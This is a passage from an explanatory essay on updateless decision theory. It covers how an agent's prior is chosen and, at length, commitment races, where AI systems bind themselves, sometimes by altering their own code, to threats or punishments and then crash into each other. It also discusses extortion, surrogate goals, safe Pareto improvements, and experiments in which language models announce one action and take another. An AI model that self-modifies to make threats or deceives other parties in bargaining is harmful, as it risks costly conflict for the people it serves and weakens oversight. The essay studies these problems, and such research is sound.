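*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines an extreme case, in which the prior already contains nearly all the mathematics that matters. It uses a *universal inductor*, a logical inductor that receives no theorems as it runs. Instead, the agent conditions the inductor's probabilities on whatever facts it wants to include. Suppose the agent takes the probabilities this inductor would reach if it ran forever and conditions them on the first n binary digits of pi. If n is large enough, the agent will be almost certain of every later digit.

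The reason is that the inductor gives the complete sequence of digits some positive probability. Suppose this is one in a million, and all sequences beginning with the same n digits have a combined probability of one in 990,000. Given those n digits, the full expansion of pi has a probability of 990,000/1,000,000, or 99%. The agent must therefore be at least 99% sure of each later digit, including digits it has never computed.

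If a predictor now uses a distant digit as a logical coin, this agent adopts the selective policy described earlier and agrees to pay only when it is almost certain nobody will ask. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this the best outcome, although the outcome depends on how the predictor imagines the digit being different.

A commenter objected that an inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute, and that the puzzle is about questions an agent can't answer in advance. The objection is correct for any inductor that runs for a limited time. The result holds only for one that runs forever, so it doesn't show that a real agent could avoid the puzzle. But it does show that a designer who uses a logical inductor as the prior must also specify how long to run it first.

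Another comment on the post suggests how to choose the amount of mathematics in a particular case. At first, nobody can learn anything about the parity of a certain digit. During this time, the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit has one parity. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it has the other parity, the predictor pays the agent $10 with a probability equal to the earlier estimate. An agent that the predictor can rely on to pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 under the beliefs that everyone held at the start. Because the predictor makes its estimate before it knows the digit, it never has to imagine false mathematics.

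In this case, the agent does best with a prior that contains as much mathematics as the predictor had when it made its estimate. If the prior contained more, the agent might already know the digit and refuse to pay. A prior with less can also hurt the agent, because a predictor that knew the digit all along could have chosen it to collect the money. But predictors decide at different times and with different amounts of computation, so no fixed amount of mathematics is right for all of them.

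### Must an agent trust its own prior?

In Demski's dialogue, the imaginary critic argues that an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The critic appeals to Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), which connects the accuracy of beliefs with their practical value.

Levinstein uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to show that a practically rational agent will measure the inaccuracy of its probabilities with a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which assigns penalties so that an agent always expects its own probabilities to receive a lower penalty than any others. The right rule for the agent depends on the decisions it expects to face.

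Suppose an agent thinks a claim is 70% likely, and someone will offer it a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. The price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1. If the agent acted as though the claim were only 50% likely, it would turn down the bet at any price between 50 and 70 cents. Prices in that range come up a fifth of the time, and the agent expects to gain an average of 10 cents on those bets. By its own reckoning, acting on the 50% figure would cost it 2 cents per offer.

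An agent that thinks the claim is 50% likely would also expect to lose 2 cents by acting as if it were 70% likely. By this argument, every agent should use the prior it already has, so the argument can't help someone who is still deciding which prior to give an agent.

Demski replies that the argument covers only beliefs the agent can write down in full. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She knows that Bob has seen a reliable forecast and now puts the chance at either 90% or 10%, but she doesn't know which. With the same kind of bet, she expects to do 8 cents better per offer by using Bob's probability instead of her own. So she can trust Bob's beliefs more than hers without knowing what they are. For the same reason, she can trust the beliefs she will have tomorrow.

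The *reflection principle* states this kind of trust as an equation. If A is the agent's current self and B is Bob or its later self, then

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

In words, if Alice learned that Bob gave rain a probability of 90%, she would give it 90% too.

The critic accepts this but sees no need for Alice to change her prior. Her prior already specifies how to respond to Bob's beliefs, so she can treat them as an observation like any other. Demski answers that this may not be possible when the other beliefs are as complex as her own, because Alice's prior would have to cover every form they might take. Even ten probabilities, each rounded to the nearest percentage point, can take more than 10²⁰ combinations. The critic suggests that updating may then be a substitute that takes less computation than planning a response to each of them. Demski grants that this is one way to see it but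 worries that this view still treats UDT as the ideal that limited agents should approximate.

The reflection principle also leaves open which beliefs an agent should use to choose its policy. Before a counterfactual mugging, an agent knows that its later belief about the coin will be more accurate than its current 50%, but it still wants its later self to pay if the coin lands heads. So an agent can trust another set of beliefs about the facts without wanting to use them as its prior. Demski's reply shows that an agent can doubt its prior, but we need a further argument to establish what should replace it.

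### Two human priors

Demski supplies one by asking the critic to imagine that people have discovered the correct human utility function, can build an AI system that applies UDT to it, and only have to choose the prior. The critic says they should use their own prior and that, since they can't write it down, the system should estimate it by studying people. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and the system will be able to tell which is right. P₂ is bad enough that, according to P₁, acting on it would be a catastrophe, and acting on an even mixture of the two might be one too.

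We can add numbers to see when the mixture leads to disaster. Suppose the priors disagree about a remote possibility, W, which nobody can check before the system acts. P₁ gives W a probability of 1/1,000 and P₂ gives it 1/2. The system can protect what people have, which is worth 100 if W is false and nothing if W is true. Or it can stake everything on W, which is worth 1,000 if W is true and nothing if W is false.

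| | Protect | Stake everything |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value under P₁ | 99.9 | 1 |
| Expected value under P₂ | 50 | 500 |
| Expected value under an even mixture | 74.95 | 250.5 |

Suppose the designers simply averaged the two priors, giving W a probability of about 25%, and the system then discovers that people hold P₁. What people believe is no evidence about W, so the probability stays the same and the system stakes everything, which people would consider a catastrophe. An updateful system with the same averaged prior would do so too.

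The designers could avoid this by linking the two questions, so that the system gives W a probability of 1/1,000 if P₁ is the right prior and 1/2 if P₂ is. An updateless system can then plan to protect what people have in the first case and stake everything in the second. This plan has an expected value of (99.9 + 500)/2 = 299.95, which is higher than that of either action alone. For the two envelopes, cousin_it gave the same solution.

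But the solution fails if the reward in W depends on what the system would have done in the other case. Suppose the 1,000 goes only to a system that would stake everything whichever prior it found to be right. The flexible plan is now worth 99.9/2 = 49.95, while staking everything regardless is still worth 250.5. An updateless system will therefore stake everything even when it has learned that P₁ is right. To prevent this, the designers need a system that replaces its original prior with the correct one when it learns which that is, even though this lowers expected value under the original prior.

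The critic agrees that the system should be updateful about which prior is right. Demski replies that the critic has invented open-minded UDT, because people are in the same position as the system. They don't know exactly what their prior is, so they too should revise it as they find out. The critic asks whether uncertainty about one's own beliefs justifies departing from UDT. Demski thinks this is slightly wrong, and that the important uncertainty is about which beliefs we endorse.

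### Is this learning or philosophy?

The commenter on Demski's post who asked about a God who rewards people for avoiding apples doubted that priors are purely subjective. They thought that working out what priors are and what they should contain was a task for philosophy, and that Demski's examples had little to do with learning. Demski agreed that the problems were very close to philosophical ones.

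Dai and Kosoy had a related disagreement in 2023, in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Dai said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy thought the choice was clearly subjective within limits, and held that there is a correct family of priors but no correct member of it. Any two priors in the family assign each possibility probabilities within some constant factor of each other. In Kosoy's view, agents with a given prior will tend to do well in universes typical of that prior, and no prior is best in all universes. To align an AI system with its user, Kosoy would have it learn the user's prior, starting from some intuitively appealing measure of simplicity.

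Kosoy expected different reasonable starting points to lead to similar results. That is plausible for a system that later adopts the user's prior, but less so for an updateless agent, which keeps its starting point. The two Solomonoff priors in the earlier example can belong to the same family, yet one leads the agent to pay $100 and the other to refuse.

Whether we call the search for a prior "learning" or "philosophy" often makes no practical difference. With the two human priors, either description allows the system to investigate which one people would endorse and then act on it. The choice of description matters when the agent discovers an ordinary fact. In the weekly mugging over a single coin toss, for example, an agent that follows Eventual Learning sooner or later stops paying. Someone who thinks that only philosophical argument should change a prior has no reason to stop, because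 the result of a toss is not an argument about what the prior should have been. The commenter was content with what UDT does in this case.

### What would count as evidence for a prior?

Demski concludes that choosing a prior for UDT requires some standard beyond accuracy, the one we usually use to judge probabilities. After a coin lands heads, the most accurate prior is one that was certain of heads, and an agent with that prior never pays. An agent that switched to the most accurate prior after every observation would end up fully updateful.

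Demski mentions in a footnote the possibility of judging a prior by how well it does over many similar cases. We can call a coin fair if its toss belongs naturally to a series in which about half the results are heads and we can't find any pattern to exploit. Over 100 tosses with 50 heads, a prior that gives each toss even odds does better than one that is certain of heads every time, even though the second is right half the time. The same test works for distant digits of pi. An agent that has computed thousands of digits, found about half of them even, and noticed no pattern has some reason to give the next digit a 50% chance of being even. The agent still has to decide which cases are similar.

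We can't use this test for possibilities that don't belong to any series, such as W or a God who never intervenes. Some people treat the prior for these as partly a matter of values. UDT multiplies the probability of each world by the utility of what happens there, so making a world ten times as probable has the same effect on the agent's choices as making everything in it matter ten times as much. One commenter on another post could make sense of an updateless agent's prior only as part of its utility function. Soto has similarly suggested that choosing a prior will involve almost ethical reflection about which worlds we care about and which we are willing to give up. On this view, the evidence for a prior includes whatever helps us work out what we value. It also means that two agents could agree on every observable fact, reason without error, and still commit to incompatible policies.

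## Does committing early help when other agents can commit too?

Incompatible policies do no harm until the agents that hold them meet. Once they can meet, it is doubtful that committing early gives an agent any advantage, because the other agent can commit early too. This is the second question on which defenders and critics of updatelessness disagree.

### Two drivers who both want to go first

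Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken for these payoffs, with Alice's given first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Bob is updateful, an updateless Alice can safely adopt a policy of always daring, because he would lose 1 by swerving and 10 in a crash. An updateless player in effect decides before updateful ones do. As Demski explains in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), it can bully them or refuse to respond to their bullying, and they have to adapt.

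Suppose Bob is updateless too. His position would be weaker if he knew Alice's move, so he chooses his policy without using that knowledge, and she does the same. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that they are then back in ordinary Chicken, where both players move at once.

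Each driver must now rely on a prior. Alice should dare if she thinks the probability that Bob will swerve is above 18/19, or about 95%. Suppose she puts it at 96%, because she expects most drivers to be updateful. She then expects −0.4 from daring and −0.52 from swerving, so she dares. If Bob has the same opinion of her, they crash and get −10 each, even though each chose correctly given their own prior.

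The philosopher Allan Gibbard described this crash long before UDT existed. His *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) replies to McClennen, who defended resolute choice. It considers a rule under which each player acts as if they were choosing first and their opponent would then respond. A driver may reasonably think, "If I am going to drive on, my opponent expects me to", since both may know the same theory of rational play. But it doesn't follow that if the driver were to drive on, the opponent would have foreseen it and swerved.

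Gibbard compares this to a person who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but must state the total correctly to collect them. This person can think, "If I conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." But choosing $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking. In a counterfactual mugging, an agent can count on the predictor's response because the predictor would have responded to a different policy, but Alice can't count on a response from a driver who isn't looking.

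### The commitment races problem

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It arises among agents that judge their options only by expected consequences, regardless of how those options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, the first to commit can dictate terms to the other.

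"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn and choose, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and gives way to any commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thinks the race gives agents a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as they can.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

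The two systems might clash, for example, when dividing 100 units of a resource of which the first can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If the first insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully demanding more than its fair share.

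Kokotajlo argues that even such capable systems may commit before they are wise enough to notice the danger. Agents benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing a little sooner. People seldom fight ruinous wars over threats, but an AI system could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem would be serious.

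One commenter objected that throwing out your steering wheel is pointless if the other driver is blindfolded. A driver could wear a blindfold to remove the other's reason to commit. Kokotajlo answered that wearing one is a gamble too, since whether it helps depends on what the other driver does. A blindfold also protects a driver less when agents predict each other by reasoning instead of by watching.

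### When thinking gives too much away

Soto developed this last point in 2024. Thinking about what a rival will do means roughly simulating it, and even a little thought about a game's incentives can reveal something about the rival's strategy. Suppose Alice starts reasoning about Bob and comes to expect him to dare. If she would then swerve, and Bob can predict this, he has a reason to dare. Alice may see this danger after a few seconds and commit to daring before she thinks any further, but if Bob does the same, they crash.

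Greater computing power doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Demski's post argued that nobody can exploit an agent for thinking more, and proposed a program that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Wei Dai asked what a human should do against this program if it had enough computing power to simulate the human's decisions. Dai would drive straight, expecting the program to foresee this and swerve. The commenter agreed that it would.

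Someone else asked how updateless agents could race at all, since each agent's decision is a mathematical fact about its program and neither decision comes first, however long the agents take to discover them. Soto replied that neither agent knows these facts while it is still reasoning. If Alice believes that Bob is simulating her and will respond to what he finds, she has a reason to settle on daring before she considers anything that might change her mind. Soto doesn't know how common such beliefs are. The main worry is an AI system that has just begun to reason about other agents and whose beliefs may still be wild.

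### A race to know the least

Demski's 2019 post argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than a few unlucky priors. A UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game, because deciding early can never hurt if it can still choose to decide later. It wants to announce its commitments before the other agents do, so that they have to react to its rules, but it also wants to know how they will react.

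If two such agents meet, each tries to commit to a policy before the other does, without letting its choice depend on what it learns about the other. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Choosing a policy for dealing with another agent's policy is much harder than choosing a single action, but an agent that wants to commit first has to choose quickly and in a way simple enough for others to predict the result.

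An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Chicken has one equilibrium in which Alice dares and Bob swerves, and another in which Bob dares and Alice swerves. The payoffs don't favour either one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists multiple equilibria as a possible cause of conflict, since each side can act rationally and still make demands that are incompatible with the other's plans.

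Most accounts of how players settle on one equilibrium assume that they play the game many times, in reality or in imagination, and learn from the results. For example, drivers who meet on the same road every day might learn to give priority to whoever is going uphill. An updateless agent chooses its policy before it has any history to learn from. Demski compares two such agents to people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many more equilibria, some of them terrible. But without learning, Demski sees no natural way for the agents to reach an equilibrium at all.

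An updateless agent can coordinate with itself because all its possible selves share a prior, but Alice and Bob have no common past self, so they may not share one. People's beliefs are often similar because they have all spent their lives learning about the same world. If Alice and Bob each set aside what they have learned, they lose that reason to expect agreement. Two agents might even start from Solomonoff priors based on different programming languages, and so disagree about how often rivals swerve.

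Demski concludes that an updateless agent coordinates with itself but, as a result, fails to coordinate with others. Demski still recommends being updateless about observations, but is more doubtful about being updateless about logic, and is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. One suggestion is to build agents that learn from experience how to handle the problems UDT gets right. These agents would construct their priors with more knowledge of what is possible, so the priors might be more likely to match.

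### Learning about a bully without giving in

The race to commit depends on agents giving way to commitments they discover. Several people have replied to Soto and Kokotajlo that an agent doesn't have to give way. Alice can learn everything about Bob and still follow a policy that leaves him no better off than if he had dealt with her fairly. Learning about him then can't hurt her, and he has no reason to rush to commit.

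In Chicken, a fair joint policy would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver −0.5 on average. Suppose Bob refuses and commits to daring. If Alice then dares with probability r, he gets −10r on average, so any r above 5% makes bullying worse for him than tossing the coin. At 6%, he expects −0.6. Alice expects −1.54, compared with −1 if she always swerved, but she faces this only if Bob goes ahead. If Bob could foresee her policy, he would toss the coin.

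Yudkowsky made the same argument about dividing $10. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and couldn't improve on this by making the demand earlier or by reasoning at a higher level. In Yudkowsky's view, races to commit first happen only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments.

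Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for players with different ideas of fairness to avoid a total breakdown. Each player lists the outcome it considers fair, followed by others it would accept, each worse for both sides but especially for itself. If the first outcome is worth 100 to each player, the next might be worth 98 to the player conceding and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98. Unless one player has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet. A player gains nothing by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because the concessions it receives always leave it slightly worse off.

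### When the players disagree about what is fair

Soto answers that whether such a policy works depends on what the other player believes and considers fair. Suppose Alice thinks $5 each is fair, but Bob sincerely believes he is entitled to $6. He demands it, and she accepts five times out of six. On average, Bob gets $5, Alice gets about $3.33, and they waste about $1.67 between them.

Bob could also adopt a policy of punishing Alice more the further her idea of fairness is from his, which would give her a reason to change it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to ignore such moves. Soto accepts that a superintelligence could, but asks why most would. A rule about which moves to ignore is itself an idea of fairness, and an agent's early beliefs may determine which rule it adopts. If Bob has committed to a different rule, Alice loses, and the fact that Bob loses too does little to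 help her.

DiGiovanni made a similar criticism in the 2023 essay. A policy of fair demands solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it, or if other agents choose their policies in response to it. But Alice has no good reason to be confident that Bob will respond to her policy, since she refuses to let her own policy respond to his. Sharing a decision theory is also not enough for everyone to adopt the same policy, because two agents who accept UDT may still describe their situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. Agents that learned from different rivals may also settle on different bargaining methods, since how well a method works depends on whom an agent meets.

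DiGiovanni also sees a problem with exchanging concessions. Suppose an AI system called Clippy is confident that its rival, Friendly, will back down. Clippy may refuse the exchange because it expects Friendly to demand more once the worst outcome is ruled out. Friendly could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

An agent that never gives in to threats can still suffer from them. In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out threats. The other escapes slavery by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The bomber forgets this, makes a threat over a coconut, and blows them both up. Parfit's bomber was forgetful, but DiGiovanni points out that a rational agent could do the same if it committed itself to a threat because it expected most victims to give in.

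### Making the crash less costly

If agents can't be sure of agreeing, they might still reduce the damage from failing to agree. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. They don't have to agree on a fair division before making the change.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. Their version gives an AI system a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal whose frustration does no real harm. For example, the system might come to care as much about the destruction of a worthless token as about damage to a city. An extortionist can then threaten the token instead of the city. If the system gives in exactly as often as before, the extortionist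 is no worse off, and carrying out the threat destroys only the token.

DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe another version, for players who act through computer programs that can read each other. Each program contains a default strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones:

1. The programs work out what would happen if they all followed their defaults.
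2. If all their rules replace this outcome with the same alternative, and it is better for everyone, they carry out the alternative.
3. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

Suppose Alice and Bob both dare by default, and both have a rule that replaces a crash with both of them swerving. Each then gets −0.5 instead of −10. But both would also prefer Alice daring while Bob swerves to a crash. If her rule replaces a crash with that outcome and his replaces it with the reverse, they crash after all. Some of the original bargaining problem therefore returns when they choose their rules. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which every player would want to take part and nobody would do worse than by giving in completely.

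The improvement can also change how the drivers bargain. If Alice knows that a crash will turn into both drivers swerving, daring gets her 0 or −0.5, while swerving gets her −0.5 or −1. She will dare no matter what she believes about Bob, even if she would otherwise have swerved. Bob might then refuse to take part. For the improvement to work, both drivers have to bargain as if a crash still meant a payoff of −10, and each has to convince the other that they are doing so. Such improvements can also be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, show that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in some cases, meaning that no known method is efficient for all large games of that kind.

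Soto thinks an AI system could probably learn about safe Pareto improvements early without weakening its position. Doing so would limit the damage from a race to commit, but it wouldn't settle who gets what, and the system would still have to expect its rivals to cooperate.

### Would more capable agents escape the race?

Yudkowsky has described some properties that a solution should have, but acknowledges a structural problem that nobody has shown how to solve from first principles. Dai has thought about the problem since 2009 and is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Perhaps the best that agents can do is race as cleverly as possible, with some trade and cooperation.

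Kokotajlo later became fairly optimistic about the outcome, though he still considered the problem a priority. He argued that few agents start out as pure bullies or cowards, and that most acquire some defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training, so bullying them mostly wastes resources. An agent could also learn about other things, including how to bargain well, before thinking about its rivals' commitments. Dai was less hopeful, because people often give in to threats, and AI systems that learn from people might do so too.

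DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, but objects to treating this as guaranteed. An AI system may face high-stakes bargaining before it is very good at it, and one with unusual values might think the risk of conflict is worth taking.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, published in April 2025, argued more confidently that an agent can easily resist a rival's influence by committing before it simulates the rival. Four days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that claim. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small clash from becoming a disaster in a narrower case, where both sides race and their demands overlap slightly.

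DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) tries to describe the race more realistically. Before bargaining starts, each agent decides which commitments to make, when to make them, and what to find out about the other side's commitments. It can make partial commitments while it keeps learning, and DiGiovanni counts a decision to follow UDT as a commitment. An agent can also stop listening for a while. If Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated strategy but can't yet prove that she has, she might stop listening to Bob so that he gains nothing by rushing to make a high demand. Bob might do the same to her. The model doesn't assume that the agents share a decision theory, judge each other accurately or reach an equilibrium, so it leaves open whether they end up in conflict.

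### What experiments have tested

The evidence on whether updateless agents would fall into commitment races is only theoretical. The closest experiments use language models, which nobody has shown to be updateless, and most don't let the models make binding commitments.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six games, not including Chicken, for ten rounds each. In every round, each model made a private plan, announced an action and then acted, and it could act differently from what it had announced. In groups that mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. This illustrates Demski's point that separate agents may not share conventions. It also counts against relying on experience to supply those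 conventions, at least within ten rounds.

Other studies come closer to parts of the problem. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the game of Chicken, but both players choose at once and cannot commit beforehand. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model. This suggests that language models already recognize the value of commitment, but not that they would rush to commit before learning about a rival.

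In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could read one another, as renegotiation requires. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests a remedy by giving models surrogate goals, through prompts and further training, and then presenting them with threats. DiGiovanni has begun to design tests of whether models would rule out safe Pareto improvements by committing too soon, and *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out the first steps.
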